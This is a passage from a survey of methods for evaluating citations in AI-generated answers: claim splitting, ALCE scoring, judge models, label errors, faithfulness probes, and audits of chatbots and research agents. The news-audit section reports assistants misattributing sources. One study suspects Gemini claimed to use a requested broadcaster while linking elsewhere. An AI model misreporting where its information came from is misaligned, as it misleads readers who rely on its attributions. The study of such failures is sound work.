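| SAFE's rewriting prompt | 73.4 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7 | 52 | 24 | 24 |

All three kinds of rewriting did better than no rewriting. Molecular facts did not give the most correct verdicts, so the case for them depends on the last three columns. The sample is also small, at 25 claims.

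Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that people can judge consistently whether a claim has enough context, so they prefer to ask whether the missing context would change the verdict. In one of their examples, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a search might turn up his opposition to regulating AI, and a checker would then wrongly call the claim false. To test for this, they write the fullest possible version of each claim, search for evidence on both versions separately, and compare the results. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Some of these differences are probably noise from the searches, but Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure how often two searches for the same claim would disagree.

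In another 7% to 10% of cases both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. An example is the short claim "Miller has been described as an architect", which was cut from a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Evidence about a different Miller who designs buildings would support the short claim, so the checker would reach the right verdict using evidence about the wrong person.

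### Choosing what to check

Much of a long answer makes no checkable claim because it gives advice, introduces a list or offers an opinion. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, handles each sentence in three stages. In *selection*, a language model removes whatever nobody could verify. For example, it cuts "mind blowing" from a neutron star's "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. In *disambiguation*, the model looks for multiple readings and checks whether a group of readers would agree on one, given the context. *Decomposition* then splits what remains into claims that stand alone, with inferred words in square brackets.

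One ambiguous sentence in the Claimify paper is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". It could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows that A builds solar panels and B reduces water use on farms, the model picks the second reading. If the context doesn't show which reading is right, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear.

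They compared the methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Of the sentences without a checkable claim, Claimify correctly skipped 88.3%, while SAFE, which has no instructions for such sentences, skipped only 6.5%. VeriScore, another extraction method, skipped 97.9% but also missed about a third of the sentences that contained a claim, compared with 6.1% for Claimify. One of the authors settled most of the disagreements between annotators, so the labels may be biased towards Claimify's definition of a claim.

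Discarding ambiguous sentences is honest, because a checker who guesses at a meaning may verify something the writer never asserted. But it rewards vague writing if an evaluator reports only the share of the remaining claims that are supported, as with the small T5 model in the AIS study. Evaluators should therefore report the share of discarded sentences alongside the score.

*LAQuer* lets readers choose what to check by highlighting words in the answer. In its example, the highlighted words are "They deserve to know what they are eating", from an answer about labelling genetically modified food. The system uses Gunjal and Durrett's method to rewrite them as "Consumers deserve to know what they are eating", then looks for passages that support this claim, ignoring the rest of the sentence. This suits readers who care about one fact, but it produces no score for the answer as a whole. In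 the experiments, a language model split the answers into facts, which were used in place of highlights from real readers.

### Hedges, negation and reported speech

Splitting is safe when a sentence joins claims with "and", because anyone who asserts "A and B" is committed to both. Many other sentences can't be split safely. "Harrison did not release a solo album in 1967" is true, but a program that cuts off the year leaves the false claim that he did not release a solo album. Splitting a sentence at "if" or "or" can also turn a true statement into a false one.

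Hedges can disappear in the same way, and "Harrison was 25" needs stronger support from a source than "Harrison may have been 25". Claimify tends to make the opposite error by excluding hedged sentences. For example, its model excluded as speculation a sentence stating that a development "could revolutionize transplantation". This makes sense for checking whether claims are true, but less sense for checking citations, because a source that makes the same cautious prediction fully supports the sentence.

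When a sentence reports what someone said, the splitter has to keep the speaker in the claim. If it shortens "According to his biographer, Harrison was 25" to "Harrison was 25", the checker will look for evidence of Harrison's age instead of evidence that the biographer gave that age. *CREDENCE* (2026), a splitting system for fact-checking, therefore requires its claims to keep reporting verbs.

Even a careful reader can't always tell how much of a sentence is attributed to a source. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that begins "According to CNN", calls solar power one of the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and adds that it could dominate the US grid within ten years. The forecast may be CNN's or the writer's. An attribution can also be missing from an answer before it is split into claims. PerplexityAI copied a *Guardian* writer's tribute to the actor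 Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia and presented it as its own statement. Wikipedia supported the claim that the writer had said this, but Min and colleagues counted the unattributed version as unsupported.

### How far splitting changes verdicts

*MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking claims in pieces barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for smaller specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. Later experiments help explain why the results vary.

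The size of the pieces affects how accurately they are checked. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checker often accepted an unsplit compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that adjusting the split to the model doing the checking raised accuracy on compound claims from PerplexityAI by an average of 0.12.

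In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how much a rigid split can harm accuracy. They tested three small open models on four datasets, having them break each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. This lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, in the worst case from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy on average.

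Part of the problem is that evidence can support each part of a claim without supporting the whole claim. One document might show that a footballer named George Harrison was 25, and another that the musician George Harrison released an album in November 1968. On one dataset, splitting claims lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 67.4% to 51.4%, but it raised the share of "supports" verdicts whose quoted evidence entailed the claim, according to an entailment model, from 29.7% to 72.5%.

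Other combinations fail only at the level of the whole answer. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) studied long answers to 198 questions about cryptocurrency and identified seven types of error that claim-by-claim checks do not reliably catch.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that the evidence has to be split along with the claim. They divided 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each claim and judged whether the claim was true. A language model that saw the rumours whole scored 0.564 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives true and false rumours equal weight. It scored 0.627 when given the smaller claims, each with its own evidence and the annotators' verdict, and 0.587 when each smaller claim was followed by all the evidence.

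That supports their argument, but the result depended heavily on the annotators' verdicts. Without them, the model scored 0.549, below its score on whole rumours, even with the evidence neatly divided. An automatic checker has no such verdicts. On a second dataset, MMM-Fact, where the model had neither verdicts nor divided evidence, splitting lowered its score from 0.755 to 0.688.

It also matters which text the checker splits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave language models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The models either split the candidate into claims, judged it whole, or split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each piece.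 These are the percentages of correct labels on ASQA, a set of questions with several valid answers:

| Judge model | Candidate split | Candidate whole | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |

Splitting the candidate did worst because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer omits. Explicitly asking the models to consider completeness did not close the gap. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference rather than omit information, splitting the candidate was 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than judging it whole.

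For someone checking citations, an omission usually isn't a failure of support, so the ASQA figures reflect completeness more than whether sources back an answer's claims. Zhang relabelled 60 of the items by hand and accepted answers that were correct but incomplete. This reversed the ranking. Splitting the candidate now gave 54 or 55 correct labels, judging it whole gave 52 or 53, and splitting the reference gave 50 to 52. Those differences are too small to show which method is best, but they came from changing the definition of "supported" on only nine items.

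## Scoring citations automatically: the ALCE measures and their judges

Zhang's ranking of three checking methods reversed when he applied a different definition of "supported" to nine items. A program that scores citations automatically needs that definition fixed in advance. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, fixed one for ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark of 3,000 questions. The system under test receives a question and a large collection of passages of about 100 words each, then writes an answer in which each sentence may cite up to three passages. A second model, the judge, decides whether the cited passages support the sentences.

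### Citation recall and precision

Let s be a sentence in the answer and C the set of passages it cites. The judge φ returns 1 if a text entails s and 0 if it does not.

1. The *citation recall* of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, with the passages in C joined into one text. Otherwise it is 0.
2. A citation c in C is *irrelevant* if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, c does not entail s alone, and the other passages entail s without it.
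3. The *citation precision* of c is 1 if s has recall 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's recall is the share of its sentences that their citations fully support, and its precision is the average of its citations' precision scores. In research on search engines, "recall" instead means the share of useful documents that a search finds.

These are the scores for "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released", given a judge that makes no mistakes:

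| Sources cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (date of birth) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (release date) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 (album cover) | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 and another page with the date of birth | 1 | 1/3 |

The entailment needs both source 1 and source 2, so both citations count as relevant. Source 4 contributes nothing and lowers precision to 2/3.

Gao and colleagues did not want to punish redundancy, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. Their definition tolerates redundant sources when each supports the whole sentence. But in the last row, two pages give the same *part* of the evidence. Either could be removed as long as the other stays, so both count as irrelevant and only source 2 keeps its point. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure wrongly penalizes partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to recognize partial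 support, with poor results.

Such details can change which system looks best. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores for seven models under both ALCE's measures and a revised version. GPT-3.5 had the lowest precision of the seven under ALCE, at 39.5, but ranked fourth under the revision, at 72.3. Its recall hardly differed, at 23.7 and 26.1.

ALCE also has no rule for passages that contradict each other. If an answer cites sources 1, 2 and 3, the scores depend on what the judge makes of the two release dates:

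| How the judge treats the contradiction | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Strict logic: contradictory premises entail everything | 1 | 1/3 |
| Caution: it withholds a verdict of entailment | 0 | 0 |
| It finds the dates it needs and ignores source 3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Under strict logic, source 3 is irrelevant because sources 1 and 2 suffice. Source 1 is irrelevant too, absurdly, because sources 2 and 3 contradict each other and so entail Harrison's age without his date of birth. The third kind of judge produces the same scores as for source 4, so nobody reading them could tell a page that disputes the release date from one that describes the cover. (The evidence models of van Benthem and Pacuit, covered later, are built for such conflicts.)

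A system can also easily get high citation scores by copying. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited the passage they came from. On the ASQA questions, citation recall and precision were both 98.7, but the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

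### How a judge works

ALCE's judge is TRUE, an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, trained on six collections of text pairs labeled for entailment or a similar relation. ALCE's program puts each passage's title before its text, joins the passages, and gives TRUE the result as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. TRUE outputs 1 if it classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis. Researchers call this kind of check AutoAIS because a classifier replaces the human raters of the AIS framework.

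ALCE's judge takes over only the second stage of the AIS raters' work. The raters first decide what a sentence means in context, whereas the judge receives the sentence without its context. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where the judge has nothing to identify "it". A judge that sees "He was 25 when it came out" next to two documents about Harrison may use the documents to decide what "he" and "it" refer to. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source to prevent this.

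The newer kind of judge is a general language model with written instructions. It can explain its verdict and use more labels than yes and no. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports about 85% accuracy for GPT-4 on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. The paper cautions against optimism about this result because New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and a model may be biased when it judges its own output.

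Giving the judge more context does not necessarily help it work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) added the user's question and the full answer to GPT-3.5's input and saw no improvement. The model sometimes rejected evidence that supported the claim because the evidence didn't answer the question. Rewriting the sentence to stand alone, as Gunjal and Durrett do, avoids that confusion.

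### Right totals from wrong verdicts

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human annotators on answers from three systems. It agreed with them on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments (Cohen's kappa 0.698 and 0.525). The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that TRUE flagged as irrelevant. The flaw with partial support explains some of these disagreements.

The systems' overall scores from TRUE and from people matched much better than this. On ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the model Vicuna had a recall of 13.6 using TRUE's judgments and 13.4 using people's. The scores can be this close because a judge's errors can cancel out. This is easy to check with AttributionBench, which Li and colleagues balanced so that exactly half of the claims are supported. The figures below are for 600 claims from AI search engines,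 and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Judge | Wrongly accepted (% of claims) | Wrongly rejected (% of claims) | Share it would report as supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 16.2 | 15.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4, verdict only | 33.2 | 3.5 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 19.5 | 8.5 | 61.0 |

TRUE misjudges nearly a third of the claims, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancel, so its estimate of the share of supported claims is almost exactly right. GPT-4 without reasoning misjudges only slightly more claims, but nearly always by accepting unsupported ones, so it would report 80% support instead of 50%. An accurate overall rate therefore doesn't mean the verdict on any one citation is reliable, and the errors may not cancel in the same way on other data.

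The total also becomes less reliable once a system optimizes for it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall as measured with TRUE. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points when measured with TRUE but by only 4.6 when judged by people. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points.

AttributionBench combines seven datasets and scores judges by macro-F1, on which guessing would get about 50. TRUE averaged 72.2 on four of the datasets, and GPT-4 with reasoning averaged 73.3. Training on similar examples raised GPT-3.5 to around 80. All of these judges did poorly on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in various fields. TRUE scored 54.5 there and GPT-4 scored 59.2.

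Li and colleagues also studied 321 of GPT-3.5's errors by hand. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail. For instance, it accepted "became a traitor" as supported by a source that described a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". Stricter instructions mostly traded wrong acceptances for wrong rejections.

A further 26.8% arose because the annotators had often read the whole web page, while the model received only an excerpt. Li and colleagues include in this group a claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, which they consider impossible to support from the excerpt. According to the excerpt, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a match "24 years earlier". Since 2026 minus 24 is 2002, a reader who takes "the finals" to mean the World Cup finals could reasonably accept the claim, as the original annotator did. Li and colleagues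 may therefore have misclassified this example.

### Wrong labels and changed rankings

If the human labels are unreliable, a judge's correct answers may be scored as errors. *Verify with Caution* proposed looking for doubtful labels where a good judge disagrees with the annotators. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks.

They ran four large language models on the examples and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three further checks by language models removed cases where the reasoning was incomplete, illogical or unfaithful. Two of the researchers examined each of the remaining 344 examples by hand. They concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. The wrong labels made up 6.7% of the full 1,749 examples, and the ambiguous examples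 made up 9.1%.

Seo and colleagues had already used a language model to discard about 42% of the original examples because the statement was unverifiable or unclear when read alone, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". They warn that their error rates therefore don't apply to the original benchmarks.

They sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share (%) | Example or description |
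|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7 | The document gives part of a person's name, the claim gives all of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6 | A key phrase has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1 | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1 | The document has 1000.3, the claim has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5 | – |

AIS leaves most of these cases to the generic hearer, but a benchmark can't do this because each example needs one label. Different benchmarks seem to have labeled such cases differently. The two best judges, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

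Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. These are five of the nine judges, with scores in macro-F1:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on a reasoning model's output | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained the same way | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

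MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically to check claims against documents. On the old labels, it seemed to beat much larger reasoning models. Because it is also far cheaper to run, that result would have been a strong argument for using it.

Some of MiniCheck's fall may come from the correction procedure. Seo and colleagues re-examined a label only if a large language model disagreed with it, so they missed any errors that such models share with the annotators. They left the four models used for this check out of the ranking, but the remaining large models probably resemble those four more than MiniCheck does. The ambiguous examples were all included because a strong model had disagreed with their original labels, which helps explain why o1 scored only 9.4 on them when marked against those labels.

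MiniCheck is more clearly weak on harder material. Hover requires the checker to combine several documents, and checking Harrison's age requires the same kind of combination on a small scale. On Hover, MiniCheck scored 74.9, while o1 scored 85.3 with nine worked examples in its instructions. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Adding 25,200 artificial examples of multi-step reasoning to another small model's training data raised its scores from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

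Judges have improved since, but their accuracy depends as much on the task as on the model. In Zhang's comparison, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same items varied by almost 20 percentage points, depending on which text it split into claims. People who build evaluations often check their judge on a small sample. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) calibrated theirs in *Cited but Not Verified* by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. A judge that is right in 90 of 100 such cases could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 84% to 96%.

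Their framework also judges each pair of claim and source separately. Harrison's age would fail against source 1 and against source 2, because neither page contains it. A claim that needs two sources can pass only if the passages are joined, as they are in ALCE.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

ALCE treats support as all or nothing. Xu and colleagues give three arguments that this is a poor proxy for what people want from citations.

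A source can support a claim and still be a bad choice. A science-fiction film script may explain inertia correctly, but a reader would rather have a physics book, and ALCE gives both full marks. A source that supports only part of a sentence is also better than nothing if the system found no better one. In ALCE, however, an answer that cites only source 2 for Harrison's age gets zero, the same as an answer with no citation, even though source 2 provides part of the evidence.

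Xu and colleagues also point out that some sentences need no citation. Suppose an answer gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, each with its source, and continues, "So he was 25." The last sentence follows from the two before it. Xu and colleagues would leave it out of the score, but ALCE would give it a recall of 0 if it had no citation of its own. Wallat and colleagues describe a related distortion, in which averaging over the existing citations rewards useless ones. When asked how long the character Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*, a model attached three citations to the title, which was already in the question, and none to the answer, "three months".

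Xu and colleagues had annotators read all ten passages that the system had retrieved, including those it didn't cite. The annotators decided where each sentence of the answer came from, proposed citations to add or remove, and rated the citations from 1 to 5. They traced 87.0% of sentences to the passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's own knowledge and 0.6% to the user's question. Of the ratings, 62.0% were 5 and 10.3% were 1, but more than a quarter were in between.

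A language model can follow the same procedure, and Xu and colleagues call this version CiteEval-Auto. They compared it with entailment-based scores on 1,000 answers. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between each automatic score and the human ratings.

| Automatic score | Judge | Per sentence | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment recall, AutoAIS | T5-XXL classifier | 0.409 | 0.223 |
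| Entailment recall, later variant | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

This is weaker evidence against yes-or-no support than it looks. The annotators and CiteEval-Auto both used CiteEval's guidelines, which gives CiteEval-Auto an advantage over measures built for another purpose. More than half of the per-sentence improvement, from 0.409 to 0.607, comes with the second score, which still tests for entailment but uses a much stronger judge. That variant also treats some sentences differently, so the judge may not account for all of that gain. CiteEval-Auto's correlation dropped substantially when Xu and colleagues removed the step that identifies sentences needing no citation, and a yes-or-no measure could adopt that step without switching to graded scores.

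Only their objection about partial support concerns degree. The other two concern the quality of the source and which sentences to score. A single rating from 1 to 5 mixes all three together, so a 3 could mean that evidence is missing, that a citation is redundant or that the source is unreliable. Someone fixing the answer needs to know which problem it has. The annotators' proposed edits preserve this information and are arguably more useful than the ratings.

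Rashkin and colleagues defended the yes-or-no question partly because it is simpler for raters. People seem able to handle graded ratings, since CiteEval's annotators agreed about as well on theirs (Krippendorff's alpha 0.774) as the AIS raters did on support (0.69 to 0.79), although the material was different. The case for simplicity is stronger for machines. Eswaran and colleagues revised the instructions for their automated judge of cryptocurrency reports several times, and it never matched human experts' exact scores, but it reliably identified critical failures. Their scores covered qualities such as depth and relevance, not citations alone, so this is only a loose comparison.

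A simple yes-or-no verdict has a drawback, because "no" covers both sources that contradict a claim and sources that never mention it. Seo and colleagues merged "contradictory" into "not attributable" when they combined their 14 benchmarks, and Onweller and colleagues give a claim 0 in either case. For the claim that the album came out in November 1968, source 3 and source 4 would get the same verdict, though a reader would want to know about the contradiction in source 3 much more urgently.

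Matching words will not separate sources that are silent on a claim from sources that contradict it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) reports that two automatic scores meant to make this distinction had an AUC of 0.008. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the scores put nearly every pair in the wrong order. A likely reason is that a contradicting source usually repeats most of the claim's words, while a silent source repeats few. The tests were small, and Ozturk and Aydiner ran them on their own company's system.

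Penalizing missing citations can also change a ranking. When Xu and colleagues used CiteEval-Auto to score only sentences with citations, GPT-4o ranked first (0.949, against 0.926 for Llama 3 70B). When they also counted sentences that should have had a citation but lacked one, Llama scored higher, 0.909 to 0.898. The first score is closer to the experience of people who read answers from commercial search products, since they usually see only the sources an answer cites, but the second is a fairer measure of how much of an answer they could check.

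### Whether the model used the source

These measures all concern *corroborating* sources, which support a claim, and cannot identify *contributing* sources, which influenced what the model wrote. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agents by keeping one record of what supports each claim and another of how the run unfolded. Two runs can unfold differently and still have the same support record, so that record alone is not enough to reconstruct the process.

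Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions a faithful citation should meet. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should either change the answer or lead the model to reach the same answer in another way, such as from other evidence. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a citation is faithful, but failing either is evidence against it.

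Their experiment tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them without context to other documents. The model cited random documents for the added phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

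In a later probe, Khan and Bhuyan found a similar rate, 10.8%, for random documents on the same set of questions, but only 14.0% for retrieved documents that the model hadn't cited. Their control condition, which repeats the run without the planted words, cannot account for the gap between 57% and 14%. Without those words, the input is identical to the original, where by definition the model did not cite that document for the claim. The control rate is therefore zero as long as the model gives the same response to the same input.

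Part of the gap may arise because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared. These were about two-thirds of the total, so their 57% is still 38% of all answers. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the model and the format. Command R+ first writes its answer without citations and then writes a version with them, which seems likely to encourage matching phrases to documents afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan's much smaller model wrote its answer and citations together.

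The control matters a great deal for documents that the answer already cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan chose these documents because they were already cited, so the citation rate with no words planted was 100%. With words planted, their model cited the documents somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. The planted words had, if anything, reduced the citations, although that rate alone would suggest widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, they found an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

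*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test of the first condition. The experimenter picks a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and asks the question again. For example, every "November 1968" might become "November 1970". If the model now answers 1970, it used the passages, and if it still answers 1968, it relied on memory. The experimenter discards cases where the model gives both dates or neither.

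This test is appealing because nobody has to guess at the model's intentions. But an experimenter can't apply it directly to Harrison's age, because neither source states how old he was. The test also measures what a model does when the passages contradict its memory. A model might read the date from source 2 when it matches the model's memory, but rely on memory when the passage looks wrong. The test would then misclassify the original answer.

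Ozturk and Aydiner also changed values in their sources, and their system followed the new value in all five cases of the condition they tested. This shows that the system can respond to its sources, but five cases are too few to show how often it does. Ozturk and Aydiner describe the result as partial because they didn't complete the planned test.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead examines the model's internals using activation patching, which means replacing some internal signals during a run and observing how the output changes. The method identified components that influence where the model places its citations. Intervening on those components also made citations more accurate when the model answered from several documents.

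## Auditing the citations of AI search and research agents

Someone who tests a commercial product from outside has only its finished answers and their links, and can't patch the model's internals or edit the pages it retrieves. Users rarely open those links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 4% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Auditors open the links, and Eswaran and colleagues list three things for them to measure: how many claims have a citation, how many of the cited sources support their claims, and whether the system relied on the right source when several disagreed. Audits differ in which of these they cover and in what they count, so their percentages are hard to compare.

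### Search engines, medical answers and news

In an early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested commercial search engines that write their own answers. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). *SourceCheckup* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined medical answers, and Eswaran and colleagues put the share of these that the sources did not fully support at 50% to 90%. With a range that wide, it matters a great deal whether the auditor counts single statements or whole answers.

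The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of the answers and with sourcing in 31%. Overall, 45% had at least one significant problem.

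The 31% includes answers with citations that don't support a claim, answers without any sources, and answers that misstate where their information came from. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be 18%. In 54% of Gemini's answers, the journalists noted phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" followed by a link to another outlet or no link. The journalists had asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini only claimed to do so. People who don't ask for a particular outlet may see this problem less often.

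Some failures were crude. Asked who the Pope was in May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and cited the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, for part of its answer. Others involved a single word. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source had suggested a lack of "preparation". When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian channel's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it treated the lack of coverage as a denial and concluded that, according to the channel, he had not.

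The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, based on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The improvement may be larger, because the first round used paid versions of most of the assistants. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 produced results close to the international ones. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures. The broadcasters have a stake in the results. Their journalists know the stories well, but they were judging how AI companies treated the broadcasters' work, and in the report the broadcasters ask for more control over that use.

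A smaller test gave much worse results. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec and the address of an article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 addresses led to an actual article, and that 142 of those articles, or 17% of all the addresses, matched the chatbot's summary.

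### Three checks on every citation

Research agents search the web many times before they write a long report. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, built an automatic audit for such reports and applied it to 14 models. It works as follows:

1. A program finds the citations in the report and splits the text into sentences, without using a language model.
2. It attaches each citation to its own sentence and to all the preceding uncited sentences in the same passage.
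3. It fetches the cited pages. *Link Works* is 1 if a page returns content and 0 if the page is missing, blocks access or takes too long.
4. A judge model decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence (*Relevant Content*).
5. A judge model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. *Fact Check* is 1 if the page supports them or is consistent with them. It is 0 if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is uncertain.

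The 130 questions came from two existing benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. These are the results for nine of the models, where "success" is the percentage of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations:

| Model | Success | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
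| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Dead links are rare here, unlike in Roy's test. Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94% on Link Works, and the pages are usually about the right topic. A reader who clicks on a citation and skims the page will probably be reassured, even though the page often fails the third check.

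Onweller and colleagues call the Fact Check score "factual accuracy", but it measures whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true. GPT-5.4's score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that half of what it wrote was false.

### How much of the low score comes from the test

The topic check uses only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues give no such limit for the fact check, though both checks receive the text of the same fetched page. If the fact check has the same limit, it will score anything further down a long article or report as absent. A page's opening is usually enough to show its topic but not to confirm a particular figure, so the limit alone could produce high relevance scores and low fact-check scores. Onweller and colleagues need to clarify whether the limit applies to the fact check before anyone relies on the exact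 percentages.

The rule for attaching citations also lowers scores. Suppose a report reads, "Harrison wrote the music for a film. He recorded part of it in Bombay. The album came out in November 1968," with source 2 cited at the end. Source 2 gives only the release date. The audit checks all three sentences against it, and two fail. Those failures are fair if the writer meant the citation to cover the whole passage, but they are the audit's error if the writer meant it only for the date. How much the rule lowers a model's score depends on how the model places its citations, so the rule could also change how the models rank.

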